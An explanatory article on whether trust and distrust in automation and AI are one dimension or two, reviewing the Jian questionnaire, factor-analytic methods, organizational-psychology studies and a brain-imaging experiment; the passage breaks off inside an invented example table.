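# Trust and distrust in automation and AI: one dimension or two

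## What the question is and how questionnaires try to answer it

Trust in automation is a person's attitude toward a machine that acts on the person's behalf, such as an autopilot, a self-driving car or a chatbot. It is studied mainly in human factors, the field that examines how people work with technology. Trust matters for safety because people who trust a machine too much fail to step in when it goes wrong. People who trust it too little lose its benefits. Nobody can observe an attitude directly, so most researchers measure trust by questionnaire. Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues (2025), in *To Trust or Distrust AI*, cite an estimate that 89% of publications on trust in AI use questionnaires. They add that only 6% of papers on human-AI interaction measure and report distrust.

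That neglect would do no harm if distrust were simply low trust, because one measure would then cover both. On this one-dimension view, trust and distrust are opposite ends of a single continuum, so more of one means less of the other. On the two-dimension view, they are separate attitudes, each running from low to high. Lewicki, Tomlinson and Gillespie (2006), in *Models of interpersonal Trust*, set out both positions for trust between people, and the disagreement has carried over into research on trust in machines.

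### Low trust and distrust

Most work on AI takes its definition of trust from Lee and See's review *Trust in automation* (*Human Factors*, 2004). They define trust as "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" when the individual faces uncertainty and is vulnerable. The agent may be a person or a machine. In their account, beliefs about the machine shape the attitude, the attitude shapes an intention, and the intention leads to reliance, meaning actual use of the machine, if circumstances allow. For example, an operator who trusts an automatic controller may still work by hand because there is no time to switch it on.

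Distrust has no equally well-established definition. Guo, Lumineau and Lewicki (2017), in *Revisiting the Foundations of Organizational Distrust*, found many definitions in research on organizations. Some treat distrust as a belief and others as a behavior, such as extra monitoring or arranging a backup. *In Generative AI We (Dis)Trust?* (2025), a study of Reddit discussions, defines distrust as "active suspicion and negative expectations" based on concerns about unreliability, deception or harm, which makes it an attitude that can be considered alongside trust. Lee and See instead used "distrust" to mean trust that falls short of what the machine can do. This is a failure of calibration (the match between trust and trustworthiness) and need not involve suspicion.

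A person can have little trust in a chatbot without distrusting it. Someone who uses a chatbot for the first time to find scientific articles has no reason to trust the list it gives her and no reason to suspect it. A user who has already received a list of articles that do not exist also has little trust in the chatbot, but he distrusts it as well, so he expects more fake articles and looks up every title.

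Philosophers generally accept this distinction. Jason D'Cruz's *Trust and Distrust* (2020) calls the two attitudes contraries and not contradictories: a person cannot hold both about the same matter, but can hold neither. D'Cruz, for example, neither trusts nor distrusts his colleagues as financial planners. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Trust* list the "neutral space" between trust and distrust among the uncontroversial features of trust. Paul Faulkner, however, argues that when trust is a background attitude toward a person, rather than trust in them to do a particular task, losing it leaves distrust and not a neutral gap. D'Cruz replies that this applies only to people who once trusted, not to those who never had evidence either way.

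A supporter of the one-dimension view can accept the neutral space and put it in the middle of a line from distrust to trust. But people with no opinion then share the middle with people who have strong reasons both to trust and to distrust.

### Three separate questions

Writers on this subject often run three questions together:

- **Meaning.** Are the words "trust" and "distrust" opposites?
- **Factors.** When many people answer trust items and distrust items about a system, do the answers behave like one underlying variable or two?
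- **Coexistence.** Can one person hold high trust and high distrust toward the same system at the same time?

Words with opposite meanings may not form a single factor. Scharowski and colleagues point out that the psychologists who built the standard questionnaire for "positive affect" and "negative affect" treat them as distinct dimensions, even though the terms sound like opposites. Words can also form a single factor without being opposites. Suppose half of a sample has used a flawless system and the other half a system that constantly fails and gives false answers. Ratings of "reliable" and "deceptive" will then be strongly negatively correlated, even though being unreliable is different from being deceptive.

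A questionnaire can yield two factors even if nobody who answers it holds both attitudes. For example, suppose three groups of equal size are scored from 1 to 7. Newcomers score 1 on trust and 1 on distrust, satisfied users score 7 and 1, and disappointed users score 1 and 7. Across all three groups, trust and distrust correlate at −.5, whereas perfect opposites would correlate at −1. An analysis of their answers would find two factors, although nobody in the sample trusts and distrusts at once. Conversely, one factor may describe a sample well even if five people in a thousand hold both attitudes strongly, because so few people would hardly change the correlations.

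Trust and distrust can also be opposites in meaning and still coexist. Scharowski and colleagues describe a person who happily lets a chatbot write poems but always double-checks its scientific references. That person trusts the chatbot with poems and distrusts it with references, but holds only one attitude on each task, as D'Cruz's account requires.

### The Jian scale

Much of the evidence comes from one questionnaire. Jiun-Yin Jian, Ann Bisantz and Colin Drury published it in a journal in 2000, after Jian, Bisantz and colleagues had proposed it in *Foundations for an Empirically Determined Scale of Trust in Automated Systems* (1998), a report for the US Air Force. Papers abbreviate its name as TPA, TIAS or TIA, but all of these are the Jian scale. The researchers built it from people's ratings of words related to trust and, as the HRI Scale Database's *Trust in Automation* (2025) notes,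 never defined trust itself. In practice the 12 items have to stand in for a definition. In paraphrase they are:

| Distrust items | Trust items |
|---|---|
| 1. The system deceives | 6. I have confidence in it |
| 2. It acts in an underhand way | 7. It gives security |
| 3. I suspect its intent, actions or output | 8. It has integrity |
| 4. I am wary of it | 9. It is dependable |
| 5. What it does will cause harm or injury | 10. It is reliable |
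| | 11. I can trust it |
| | 12. I am familiar with it |

Respondents rate each statement from 1 ("not at all") to 7 ("extremely"). A 1 on item 11 indicates an absence of trust, but not whether the respondent is neutral or suspicious. The two columns also differ in content, with several distrust items about bad intent and several trust items about performance. No distrust item simply calls the system unreliable, so someone who thinks a chatbot is honest but unreliable could reasonably give low ratings in both columns.

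Researchers score the answers in two ways. To get a single score, they reverse-code the five distrust items, replacing each answer with 8 minus the answer, and average all 12. McGrath, Lack and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence*, computed trust as the mean of the 12 items. The alternative is to keep a trust score, the average of items 6 to 12, apart from a distrust score, the average of items 1 to 5 left as they are. Scharowski and colleagues recommend these two scores and advise strongly against the single one. The choice can change the picture a good deal, as three invented respondents show:

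| Respondent | Trust score | Distrust score | Single score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomer with no opinion | 2.0 | 1.2 | 4.0 |
| Disappointed user | 2.0 | 6.0 | 2.0 |
| User with strong reasons on both sides | 5.0 | 5.4 | 4.0 |

Unlike the trust score alone, the single score separates the newcomer from the disappointed user. But it gives the newcomer and the user with mixed experience the same 4.0, the midpoint of the scale. How much this matters depends on how many real respondents resemble the mixed user.

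### Factor analysis

Researchers usually use factor analysis to decide whether trust and distrust are one variable or two. The method starts from the correlations between items. If people who rate "reliable" highly also tend to rate "confident" highly, both answers may have a common cause. That unobserved cause is called a factor. Kohn, de Visser and colleagues (2021), in *Measurement of Trust in Automation*, describe trust itself as a latent variable that researchers must infer.

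An item's loading is the strength of the link between the item and its factor. On the standardized scale that most papers report, a loading near 1 or −1 means that the factor accounts for almost all the variation in the answers, and a loading near 0 means that it accounts for almost none. The expected correlation between two items on the same factor is the product of their loadings. For two items on different factors, it is that product multiplied by the correlation between the factors.

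The table below shows invented loadings for two trust items and two distrust items. In the one-factor column, all four items load on a single factor, the trust items at .8 and the distrust items at −.8. In the two-factor column, each pair loads at .8 on its own factor, and the two factors correlate at −.5.

| Pair of items | One factor | Two factors |
|---|---|---|
| confident, reliable | .64 | .64 |
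| suspicious, deceptive | .64 | .64 |
| confident, suspicious | −.64 | −.32 |
| confident, deceptive | −.64 | −.32 |
| reliable, suspicious | −.64 | −.32 |
| reliable, deceptive | −.64 | −.32 |

With one factor, a trust item predicts a distrust item as well as it predicts another trust item, but with the sign reversed. With two factors, each item correlates more strongly with items of its own kind. If the two factors were uncorrelated, the last four numbers would be zero. The one-factor model is a special case of the two-factor model, because if the factors correlated at −1, the right-hand column would be the same as the left-hand one.

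In an exploratory factor analysis, the researcher does not specify in advance which items belong together. Software extracts the factors, and the researcher decides how many to keep and then rotates them, re-expressing the same solution so that each item loads mainly on one factor. Some rotations, such as varimax, keep the factors uncorrelated, while oblique rotations let them correlate. The choice matters because both sides of the dispute expect trust and distrust to correlate negatively, which an uncorrelated rotation rules out. *Towards measuring food insecurity stigma*, a validation study from public health, followed common practice. It used an oblique rotation because the factors were likely to correlate, and removed any item with a loading below .4 or with loadings above .32 on two factors. McGrath and colleagues found such a double loading in the Jian scale, where the item about being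 wary loaded at .40 on the factor with the other distrust items and at .48 on the factor with the trust items.

In a confirmatory factor analysis, the researcher assigns each item to a factor in advance, and the software finds the loadings that bring the model's implied correlations as close as possible to the observed ones. A two-factor model of the Jian scale has one more number to estimate than a one-factor model, the correlation between the factors. It can therefore always fit the data at least as closely, so the evidence for a second factor depends on how much closer the fit is.

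### Fit indices

The chi-square test checks whether the gap between implied and observed correlations is larger than chance would produce. In large samples it rejects nearly every model, often over trivial gaps, so researchers rely on other indices. The comparative fit index (CFI) measures how far the model improves on a baseline in which the items are unrelated, with 1 the best value. The root-mean-square error of approximation (RMSEA) measures misfit relative to the model's complexity, and the standardized root-mean-square residual (SRMR) is roughly the average gap between implied and observed correlations. Lower values are better for both. The usual cutoffs, which Scharowski and colleagues took from Hu and Bentler, are a CFI of at least .95, an RMSEA below .06 and an SRMR of at most .08.

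Suppose the right-hand column of the invented table were real data and a researcher fitted one factor to it. The least-squares fit sets every loading at about .65 in size, which implies correlations of about .43 in size for all six pairs. That is .21 too low for the pairs of the same kind and .11 too high for the mixed pairs. The SRMR is about .12, so the one-factor model fails to meet the cutoff.

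In practice, researchers apply looser standards than these cutoffs. *Translation and measurement properties of pregnancy and childbirth questionnaire* accepts a CFI above .90, an RMSEA below .08 and an SRMR below .10. *The persuasive power of large language models* (2026), which used a different, 11-item questionnaire on trust in AI, reports an "excellent" fit with a CFI of .978 and an SRMR of .028. However, its RMSEA of .076 does not meet Hu and Bentler's cutoff. The researchers had also adjusted the model after seeing the data, by letting two items correlate beyond what their shared factor explained.

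The cutoffs can be challenged because they come from computer simulations of particular kinds of data. Groskurth, Bluemke and Lechner (2023), in *Why we need to abandon fixed cutoffs for goodness-of-fit indices*, argue that researchers should stop applying them everywhere. *The simulation-cum-ROC approach* reports that methodologists increasingly want cutoffs tailored to each study. According to *Evaluating Model Fit of Measurement Models in Confirmatory Factor Analysis*, fit indices cause fewer problems when researchers use them to choose between candidate models than when they use them to pass or fail a single model. For trust and distrust, the difference in fit between a one-factor and a two-factor model of the same answers is therefore more useful than whether either model exceeds .95.

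## The claim from organizational psychology that distrust is a separate attitude

The two-dimension view developed in research on people who work together. Most researchers in that field treated distrust as the low end of trust until 1998, when Lewicki, McAllister and Bies proposed in *Trust and Distrust: New Relationships and Realities* that a person can trust and distrust the same colleague at once.

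### How both attitudes can grow in one relationship

The argument starts from the fact that coworkers deal with each other in many ways. Two managers may share a budget, a client and a place on the hiring committee. Lewicki, Tomlinson and Gillespie (2006), who restate the argument, call these the facets of a relationship. Coworkers have different experiences in each facet, so reasons to trust and reasons to distrust accumulate separately as they meet in more settings and get to know each other better in each. A manager who trusts a colleague because of good work on the budget can still distrust them because of a broken promise about a client.

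Lewicki, McAllister and Bies define trust as "confident positive expectations regarding another's conduct" and distrust as confident negative expectations. Because both definitions require confidence, a person can lack one attitude without having the other. People with low trust are hesitant and unsure what to expect, while people with high distrust are fearful, skeptical and watchful. People with low distrust do not have these fears, but they do not necessarily feel hope or faith.

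Research on attitudes offers a parallel in liking and disliking. *The Development and Validation of an Interpersonal Distrust Scale* (Min and Zickar, 2022) cites a 1972 study by Kaplan. In that study, the number of good things people believed about something was moderately related to how much they liked it but only weakly related to how much they disliked it. The number of bad things they believed showed the reverse pattern.

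Lewicki, McAllister and Bies suggest that high trust combined with high distrust may be the most common condition in complex working relationships, and that researchers have overestimated how common unmixed trust is. They compare working relationships to a "quasi-stationary equilibrium", a state that looks steady only because opposing forces hold it in place. Earlier theories assumed that people find mixed feelings uncomfortable and settle on one side.

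Crossing the two attitudes gives four conditions. The workplace examples here are invented:

| Trust | Distrust | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | Two accountants in different branches have exchanged a few emails. Neither has any reason to expect good or bad treatment from the other. |
| High | Low | A surgeon has worked with the same nurse for ten years without a serious mistake. She hands over tasks without checking them and would gladly take on harder cases with him. |
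| Low | High | A salesman has twice caught a colleague taking his clients. He expects it to happen again, locks his files and refuses joint projects. |
| High | High | An editor relies on a reporter whose facts have always held up but who has leaked drafts. She prints his stories and keeps her unpublished plans from him. |

Relationships usually start with low trust and low distrust because the two people know little about each other, although a reputation can change this. A run of good dealings leads to high trust and low distrust. When distrust is high and trust is low, people can hardly work together. When both are high, they cooperate but check up on each other and limit what they share.

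The editor trusts the reporter's facts but distrusts his discretion. The main difficulty is deciding whether she has two attitudes toward one person or one attitude toward each of two things he does.

### Luhmann, and McKnight and Chervany

The German sociologist Niklas Luhmann had already treated distrust as more than the absence of trust in *Trust and Power* (1979). He started from the problem that other people could do far more things than anyone can plan for. As Lewicki, Tomlinson and Gillespie summarize him, trust reduces this complexity by removing bad conduct from consideration, and distrust reduces it by treating bad conduct as likely and as something to manage. For example, a landlord who trusts a tenant does not think about unpaid rent, while one who distrusts the tenant demands a large deposit and then also stops thinking about it. A landlord who is still undecided has to keep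 considering every possibility.

Luhmann's account supports the claim that trust and distrust both differ from having no view. It supports the claim that they coexist less strongly, because a landlord cannot both ignore the risk of unpaid rent and prepare for it. Saunders, Dietz and Thornhill (2014), in *Trust and distrust: Polar opposites, or independent but co-existing?*, cite Luhmann for the idea that trust and distrust are opposites that serve the same function. They also report his view that distrust built into organizations can support trust. Managers who can rely on impersonal procedures may find it easier to see their employees as trustworthy.

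Harrison McKnight and Norman Chervany, who study information systems, argue in *While Trust is Cool and Collected, Distrust is Fiery and Frenzied* (2001) that trust and distrust also differ in emotion. In their account, distrust draws on survival instincts and brings fear, anger and even hate, while the feelings that go with trust, such as hope and security, are calmer. If they are right, a low trust score doesn't fully describe a distrustful person, because a statement like "I have no confidence in her" doesn't express fear. They also argue that someone can believe in another person and still keep distrust in reserve.

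### The case against a separate concept

Schoorman, Mayer and Davis replied in 2007 that they found "no credible evidence" for a concept of distrust that differs, in theory or in data, from trust. They were defending their 1995 model, which defines trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to someone else. That willingness depends on the other person's perceived ability, benevolence and integrity.

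Saunders and colleagues set out objections to treating distrust as a separate attitude. One is that trust always concerns a particular domain. A manager may trust a colleague to produce excellent research but not to present it to senior executives. The manager seems to both trust and distrust the colleague, but an ordinary trust scale can describe this with a high value for research and a low value for presenting. Schoorman, Mayer and Davis accept that relationships can be mixed in this sense, but they consider having both high trust and high distrust toward someone in general unlikely, and impossible to sustain.

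Another objection is that distrust is the opposite of trust, so a separate concept of it adds little. In *Trust and distrust definitions* (2001), McKnight and Chervany built one model of trust and another of distrust. Schoorman, Mayer and Davis point out that the two models are identical apart from the words "trust" and "distrust". The disposition to trust is "faith in humanity", the disposition to distrust is "suspicion of humanity", and both models include the same four beliefs about the other person.

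Questionnaires based on the one-dimension view treat distrust items as reversed trust items. For example, a scale that Mayer and Davis published in 1999 includes a statement that the respondent, given the choice, would not let senior managers have any say in issues the respondent cares about. Researchers reverse the score for this item and count it toward trust. On this view, a separate distrust scale would contain the same items, scored without the reversal.

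Defenders of the two-dimension view largely concede the objection about domains. Lewicki, Tomlinson and Gillespie say that the right answer to "Do you trust her?" is "To do what?" They give the example of a spouse who trusts the other with the children but not with the sports car. Schoorman, Mayer and Davis could use the same example to support their own position.

Lewicki, McAllister and Bies define trust as a confident positive expectation about another's conduct, and distrust as a confident negative one. For a single act, these definitions describe one dimension. The editor may be confident that the reporter will not leak the next draft, confident that he will, or somewhere in between, but cannot be confident of both. Trust and distrust can both be high only if "conduct" covers several acts.

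The redundancy objection is weaker. A firm's debts and the debts owed to it also have mirror-image definitions, yet many firms have a lot of both, so matching definitions do not prove that two quantities are one. Defenders of the distinction still need to show that trust and distrust vary separately, and they were slow to do so. In 2006, Lewicki, Tomlinson and Gillespie mentioned a few early attempts to measure distrust separately but described the measurement problems as "yet to be tackled". Lumineau (2017), who studies how formal contracts affect trust and distrust, makes the distinction on conceptual grounds and points to its "potential value", which is a reason to try it but not evidence that it holds. In the same year, Guo and colleagues still found that work on organizational distrust lacked coherence.

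Part of the dispute comes from the two definitions of trust. If trust is a willingness to be vulnerable, a person may have none toward either a stranger or a known cheat. This fits the statement by Schoorman, Mayer and Davis that a complete lack of trust and distrust "are the same thing". If trust is an expectation, the two cases differ, because the person expects nothing in particular from the stranger but expects the cheat to cheat them. The dispute is also empirical, since Lewicki, McAllister and Bies expect many people to trust and distrust a coworker at the same time, while Schoorman, Mayer and Davis expect hardly any to do so.

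### A card sort with council employees

Saunders and colleagues tested this with employees of two local councils in England that were restructuring. One council was well run and had avoided compulsory redundancies, while the other had laid people off and communicated poorly. The researchers drew a random sample of 64 employees from different levels and departments and told them only that the study was about their feelings toward the changes.

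Each participant sorted 49 cards, each with one feeling on it. Two of the cards read "trusting" and "distrustful". Twelve more came from the list of feelings and behaviors that Lewicki, McAllister and Bies connect with the two attitudes, such as "confident" or "wary and watchful", and the other 35 kept the purpose of the study hidden. Participants first separated the feelings they had from those they did not have. They then picked out the ones they felt strongly, and finally the three they felt most strongly. In an interview of about an hour, they explained their choices and said whom they had in mind. The researchers excluded eight people who had spoken about more than one target, for example a manager and the organization as a whole. The remaining 56 fell into these groups:

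| | Not distrustful | Distrustful to some extent | Strongly distrustful |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Strongly trusting** | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| **Trusting to some extent** | 16 | 1 | 0 |
| **Not trusting** | 11 | 11 | 7 |

Nobody was both strongly trusting and strongly distrustful, but one manager felt both to some extent. She thought the council had treated people fairly when it cut jobs but had held back information. Saunders and colleagues could not decide whether this was a case of coexistence. It was if the whole restructuring is one domain, but not if layoffs and communication are separate domains. Even if all eight excluded employees had also felt both, the total would be nine out of 64, so the prediction that such mixed feelings are the most common condition clearly failed in these two councils.

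The 11 people who felt neither trust nor distrust show that a lack of trust is not the same as distrust, at least as employees use the words. Saunders and colleagues conclude that trust and distrust are separate but rarely coexist. However, a one-dimension view with a neutral middle fits the table almost as well, because all but one of the 56 employees fall on a single line from strong distrust through neither to strong trust.

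The table also shows that the negative correlation between trust and distrust can be moderate even when almost nobody holds both. If each person gets 0, 1 or 2 points for trust and 0, 1 or 2 for distrust, the two scores correlate at about −.54, although only one person held both attitudes.

The interviews better support the claim that distrust differs in kind from a lack of trust. Employees tended to trace their distrust to injustice or harm, and their lack of trust to poor leadership. Nearly two thirds of those who felt neither trusting nor distrustful still felt hopeful and confident, while others were cynical. But some supposed signs of distrust were poor indicators. Nine of the ten strongly trusting employees described themselves as vigilant, which Lewicki, McAllister and Bies count as a sign of distrust. One technician said, "I do trust, but I hold a little back just to make sure." These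 employees expected no harm from their managers and saw staying alert as part of doing their job well, so checking up on someone is not by itself evidence of distrust.

The sorting method may have made the coexistence of trust and distrust look rarer than it is. Someone who has just put "trusting" on the pile of feelings they have may hesitate to add "distrustful", because the words sound contradictory. A questionnaire that uses neither word avoids this problem but has others.

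### Questionnaires with their own distrust items

Min and Zickar asked about coexistence directly and got nearly the opposite result. Of 279 undergraduates, 78% said they had trusted and distrusted the same person at the same time. Min and Zickar take this as initial support for separate attitudes. But the question covered everyone a student had ever known, while the card sort covered feelings toward one current situation. The question also did not ask how strong the feelings were or whether they concerned the same matter. A student who trusted a roommate with secrets but not with money could truthfully answer yes, which would be consistent with Schoorman, Mayer and Davis's view.

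They mainly developed a new scale, choosing 15 statements about distrust of a coworker from 141 candidates, five each on emotions, beliefs and intentions. They measured trust with an older scale by McAllister. In a sample of 770 employees, they tested a model that kept the three parts of distrust and two parts of trust separate against models that combined one part of distrust with one part of trust. The five-part model had a comparative fit index (CFI) of .94. Merging the emotional parts of distrust and trust lowered it to .68, and merging the two sets of beliefs lowered it to .78.

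Those are large drops, but the items differ in content as well as direction. The emotional trust items describe a close relationship in which two people freely share their ideas, feelings and hopes. Many people have no such relationship with a coworker but feel no hostility either. The comparison therefore shows that closeness and hostility are different, which a supporter of the one-dimension view can accept.

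Trust and distrust correlated at only −.32 in this sample. But the average score, on a scale from 1 to 7, was 5.32 for distrust and 2.84 for trust, so most respondents probably had a coworker they distrusted in mind. Leaving out well-liked coworkers weakens the correlation whether trust and distrust are one dimension or two. In a later sample, 370 employees rated people they dealt with every week, and the average distrust score was only 2.50. Min and Zickar estimated the correlation in that sample at −.62 after correcting for measurement error. They note that researchers generally regard two measures as redundant when they correlate at around .90.

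The later sample also provides the most interesting evidence, because respondents answered three surveys two weeks apart. The second survey measured trust and distrust, and the third asked how the respondent had behaved. If distrust were trust reversed, the two would correlate with each kind of behavior equally strongly but with opposite signs. They did not:

| Behavior in the third survey | Correlation with trust | Correlation with distrust |
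|---|---|---|
| Harmful acts, such as making fun of someone | −.06 | .51 |
| Helpful acts, such as giving time to help with work problems | .45 | −.19 |
| Risk-taking, such as sharing sensitive information | .36 | −.09 |

Trust was related to helping and distrust to harming. How much people distrusted a coworker predicted fairly well whether they reported harmful acts, while how much they trusted the coworker hardly predicted it. This is hard to explain with a single dimension, and it is the best evidence among these studies against the objection that a separate concept of distrust adds nothing.

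One reason for caution is that trust predicted more harmful acts, not fewer, once Min and Zickar took distrust into account. Some people may really harm coworkers they both trust and distrust, but respondents who give high ratings to almost any statement would produce the same pattern. Min and Zickar kept only respondents who passed at least 11 of 12 attention checks, which reduces this risk but doesn't remove it. Another reason for caution is that all the measures were self-reports, so the table shows what people say they did.

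The row on risk-taking also bears on the emotional version of the theory. Drawing on McKnight and Chervany, Min and Zickar expected distrust to be more strongly linked than trust to people's willingness to take risks, because distrust is the more intense feeling. In fact, the link with trust was much stronger. Distrust may be the more intense emotion, but it did not dominate decisions as the theory suggests.

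Wildman, Thayer and colleagues (2025), in *Interpersonal trust and distrust at work*, built scales directly on the definitions of Lewicki, McAllister and Bies and tested the scales in four studies with working people. They report that trust and distrust are distinguishable attitudes and that people can hold both toward the same target. Distrust of a supervisor also helped predict emotional exhaustion and harmful behavior at work beyond what trust predicted, in line with Min and Zickar's results.

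Wildman and colleagues found that trust and distrust each divide into a part about competence and a part about intent. Because their scales for both attitudes cover the same two subjects, a split between trust and distrust cannot simply reflect a difference in content, such as one scale asking about skill and the other about malice. The split could still come from positive and negative wording, because trust items are usually favorable statements and distrust items unfavorable ones.

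Some researchers argue that distrust is a separate attitude because people give different reasons for trust and distrust. The Institute for Public Relations' page *Topic: Distrust* summarizes a study of employees and their leaders in which lack of openness was the most frequent reason for distrust and incompetence came fourth out of five. In earlier studies of trust, people had ranked competence first and openness last. The researchers took the different order as a sign that trust and distrust are not ends of one continuum. But how often employees mention a failing depends partly on how common it is. If most leaders are competent and few are open, employees will complain more about openness even if competence matters more to them.

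### Brain imaging

Defenders of the two-dimension view often cite a brain-imaging experiment on online shopping. Dimoka (2010), in *What Does the Brain Tell Us About Trust and Distrust?*, created profiles of four online sellers, one for each combination of high or low trust and high or low distrust. Fifteen people lay in a scanner for about 34 minutes. They saw a profile for three seconds and then rated a statement about that seller from 1 to 7. Some statements expressed trust, for example that the seller "will keep my best interests in mind", and others expressed distrust, for example that the seller would act fraudulently.

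Dimoka found that trust was associated with activity in brain regions including the caudate nucleus and the orbitofrontal cortex, and distrust with activity in the amygdala and the insular cortex. Min and Zickar describe the trust regions as involved in anticipating rewards and estimating uncertainty, and the distrust regions as involved in intense negative emotion and fear of loss. This fits McKnight and Chervany's description of trust as cool and distrust as hot.

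Activity in different brain areas does not establish that trust and distrust are different dimensions. Separate nerve fibers in the skin respond to warmth and to cold, yet temperature is a single dimension. Similarly, one set of brain regions could respond more as a seller looks better and another as the seller looks worse, even if "better" and "worse" are opposite directions on one dimension. The seller with high trust and high distrust is the important case because it tests whether both kinds of activity can be high at once. Even there, a profile that contains good news and bad news may produce a reaction to each. If so, the brain data would not settle the dispute over domains.

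The experiment also has other weaknesses. The scanner recorded participants' responses as they read statements about trust or distrust, so a word like "harmful" may have caused some of the activity in regions that respond to threat. The sample was small, with only fifteen people. Dimoka also used a 5% significance threshold without correcting for the number of tests, which makes false positives more likely.

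Dimoka's questionnaire data, from 177 people, get less attention but bear more directly on whether trust and distrust are one dimension or two. In a two-factor analysis, the trust items loaded on the trust factor at .83 to .92, but they also loaded on the distrust factor at −.64 to −.74. The distrust items likewise loaded strongly on their own factor and negatively on the other. If these loadings are simple correlations between items and factors, and each item belongs to only one factor, they imply that trust and distrust correlated at between −.7 and −.9.

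That is a strong negative relationship for an experiment designed to separate the two. Across the four sellers, high trust came with high distrust as often as with low distrust. If the 177 people rated all four sellers and saw them as Dimoka intended, their trust and distrust should have been roughly uncorrelated. The wording of the items may explain part of the result. One trust item is the statement that the seller will keep the buyer's best interests in mind, and one distrust item is a doubt that the seller would act in the buyer's best interests. The second is nearly the negation of the first, as Schoorman, Mayer and Davis would expect of a distrust scale. The fraud item is different because a buyer can doubt that a seller cares about customers without suspecting a crime.

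## How automation research first concluded that trust and distrust are opposites

Automation researchers tested the relation between trust and distrust at about the same time as Lewicki, McAllister and Bies wrote about it, and reached the opposite conclusion. Jian and colleagues published the studies behind the Jian scale in a technical report in February 1998. Lewicki, McAllister and Bies published their article later that year, so Jian and colleagues do not cite it.

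Jian and colleagues had reason to doubt that trust and distrust are opposites, which earlier trust questionnaires had assumed without testing. One of them, Drury, had worked on a 1996 study of sitting, which found that comfort and discomfort involve different factors. They modeled their three studies on that one, so they were using a method by which one pair of apparent opposites had already been found to be distinct.

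### Three studies of words

In the first study, seven graduate students of linguistics or English described what trust and distrust meant to them. They also sorted 138 words from dictionaries, thesauri and older questionnaires by whether they were positively related, negatively related or unrelated to trust. They did this for trust between people, trust in automation and trust in general. Their descriptions supplied 38 more words. Jian and colleagues then dropped 60 words, either because most of the students considered them unrelated to trust in all three contexts or because the students disagreed about whether the relation was positive or negative, as they did with "assertion". The researchers report that 96 words remained, although 138 plus 38 minus 60 is 116.

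Jian and colleagues dropped words in a way that favored the one-dimension view. The students sorted words only by their relation to trust, so a word related to distrust but not to trust would have counted as unrelated. If distrust is a separate concept, some words should fit this description. The 60 discarded words include "disbelief" and "incredulity", though Jian and colleagues do not explain why they dropped each one.

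In the second study, 120 students rated the remaining words in six separate groups. One group rated how closely each word was related to trust in automated systems, for example, and another how closely it was related to distrust of automated systems. The scale had seven points, from "negatively related" to "positively related". The researchers averaged the ratings of each word within each group and compared the trust averages with the distrust averages:

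| Context | Correlation across words | Slope |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in general | −.96 | −0.96 |
| Trust between people | −.95 | −0.79 |
| Trust in automated systems | −.95 | −1.01 |

For automated systems, a word that scored two points higher on trust scored about two points lower on distrust. For people, the drop was only about 1.6 points. Jian and colleagues suggest that this difference may have arisen because raters found it unpleasant to think about distrusting people.

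Jian and colleagues also argued that the trust ratings account for about 90% of the variation in the distrust ratings (the square of the −.95 correlation is about .90), so anything else that distinguishes the two concepts could explain at most 10%. They concluded that trust and distrust lie on a single dimension and that researchers do not need separate questionnaires for them, which "greatly simplifies scale design".

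The third study used 30 words, the 15 most positively and the 15 most negatively related to trust. Thirty people, ten for each context, rated the similarity of all 435 possible pairs, which took them one to two hours. For example, participants had to rate how similar "love" and "sneaky" were as terms related to trust between people and automated systems.

To check that ten raters were enough, the researchers measured how much the average ratings changed as they added each person. The changes became small after eight or nine people, but this would happen even if the raters disagreed widely, because the tenth person contributes only a tenth of the average.

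### From word groups to 12 items

Jian and colleagues first tried a factor analysis of the ratings from the second study. They kept enough factors to explain at least 75% of the variation, which gave them nine for trust in general, six for trust between people and eight for trust in automated systems. They found the factors hard to interpret.

The results for automated systems fit the one-dimension view less well than the correlation of −.95 suggests. If trust and distrust were opposites, trust words and distrust words should appear at opposite ends of the same factors. Five of the six factors for trust between people contained both kinds of word, but only three of the eight for automated systems did. Of the other five, one consisted of "suspicion", "falsity", "cruel" and "beware", and another of "security", "assurance" and "confidence".

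However, they are weak evidence against it. The researchers used a varimax rotation, which tends to split one large factor into several smaller ones. They also had few raters for the number of words. The expert reviewers of the HRI Scale Database look for at least ten people per item, and they marked the study down for having too few. They also called its method of choosing the number of factors non-standard.

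The researchers then ran a cluster analysis on the similarity ratings from the third study. The software joins the most similar words first, then joins those groups to other words and groups, until all the words form one tree. In all three contexts, the last two branches to join were a cluster of distrust words and a cluster of trust words.

Trust and distrust words would form these two clusters whether distrust is the reverse of trust or a separate concept, because the rating scale ran from "totally different" to "almost the same" and had no answer for "opposite". A participant could call "honesty" and "lie" totally different because they are opposites, and "honesty" and "familiarity" totally different because they have little to do with each other.

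To get questionnaire items, Jian and colleagues cut the tree at a lower level, where it had about as many groups as the factor analysis had suggested. This produced 12 groups, and they wrote one statement for each. "The system is deceptive" stands for seven words, including "lie", "betray" and "cheat". "The system is reliable" stands for six, including "friendship" and "love", while "I am wary of the system" stands for "beware" alone. The split into five distrust items and seven trust items thus depends on where the researchers cut the tree, not on a theory of how much distrust should count.

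The reviewers also noticed that the groups behind the 12 items seem to match the tree diagram for trust between people, not the one for automated systems. The captions of the two diagrams were probably swapped. Jian and colleagues write that "fidelity" was paired with "loyalty" for automated systems and stood alone for people, but the labeled diagrams show the reverse. If the captions are correct, the automation scale was based on the wrong groups, which would be a serious mistake.

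A bigger gap is that, according to the reviewers, the researchers did not report how they turned the words into statements, and it is unclear whether they tested the statements. They also reported no test of the finished scale's reliability or validity. Jian and colleagues called the scale "proposed" and described how to validate it by making a system perform worse and seeing whether people rely on it less and give it lower ratings.

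### Correlations across words and across people

Each data point in the second study's correlation was a word, with its average trust rating and its average distrust rating. To find out whether people who trust a system more also distrust it less, researchers need each data point to be one person's ratings of trust and distrust in the same system.

The studies could not show how a person's trust in a system relates to their distrust of it, because different participants rated the words for trust and for distrust, and nobody rated a system they had used. Jian and colleagues acknowledge that they developed the scale to measure a general feeling of trust in automated systems, not trust in a particular system that participants had used.

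An invented example shows how far apart the two kinds of correlation can be. Suppose five people agree completely on how four words relate to trust and distrust, on a scale from 1 to 7:

| Word | Related to trust | Related to distrust |
|---|---|---|
| Dependable | 7 | 1 |
| Honest | 6 | 2 |
| Suspicious | 2 | 6 |
| Deceptive | 1 | 7 |

Each distrust rating is 8 minus the trust rating, so the correlation across words is exactly −1. The same five people now rate one chatbot:

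| User | "It is dependable" | "It is deceptive" |
|---|---|---|
| Newcomer | 2 | 1 |
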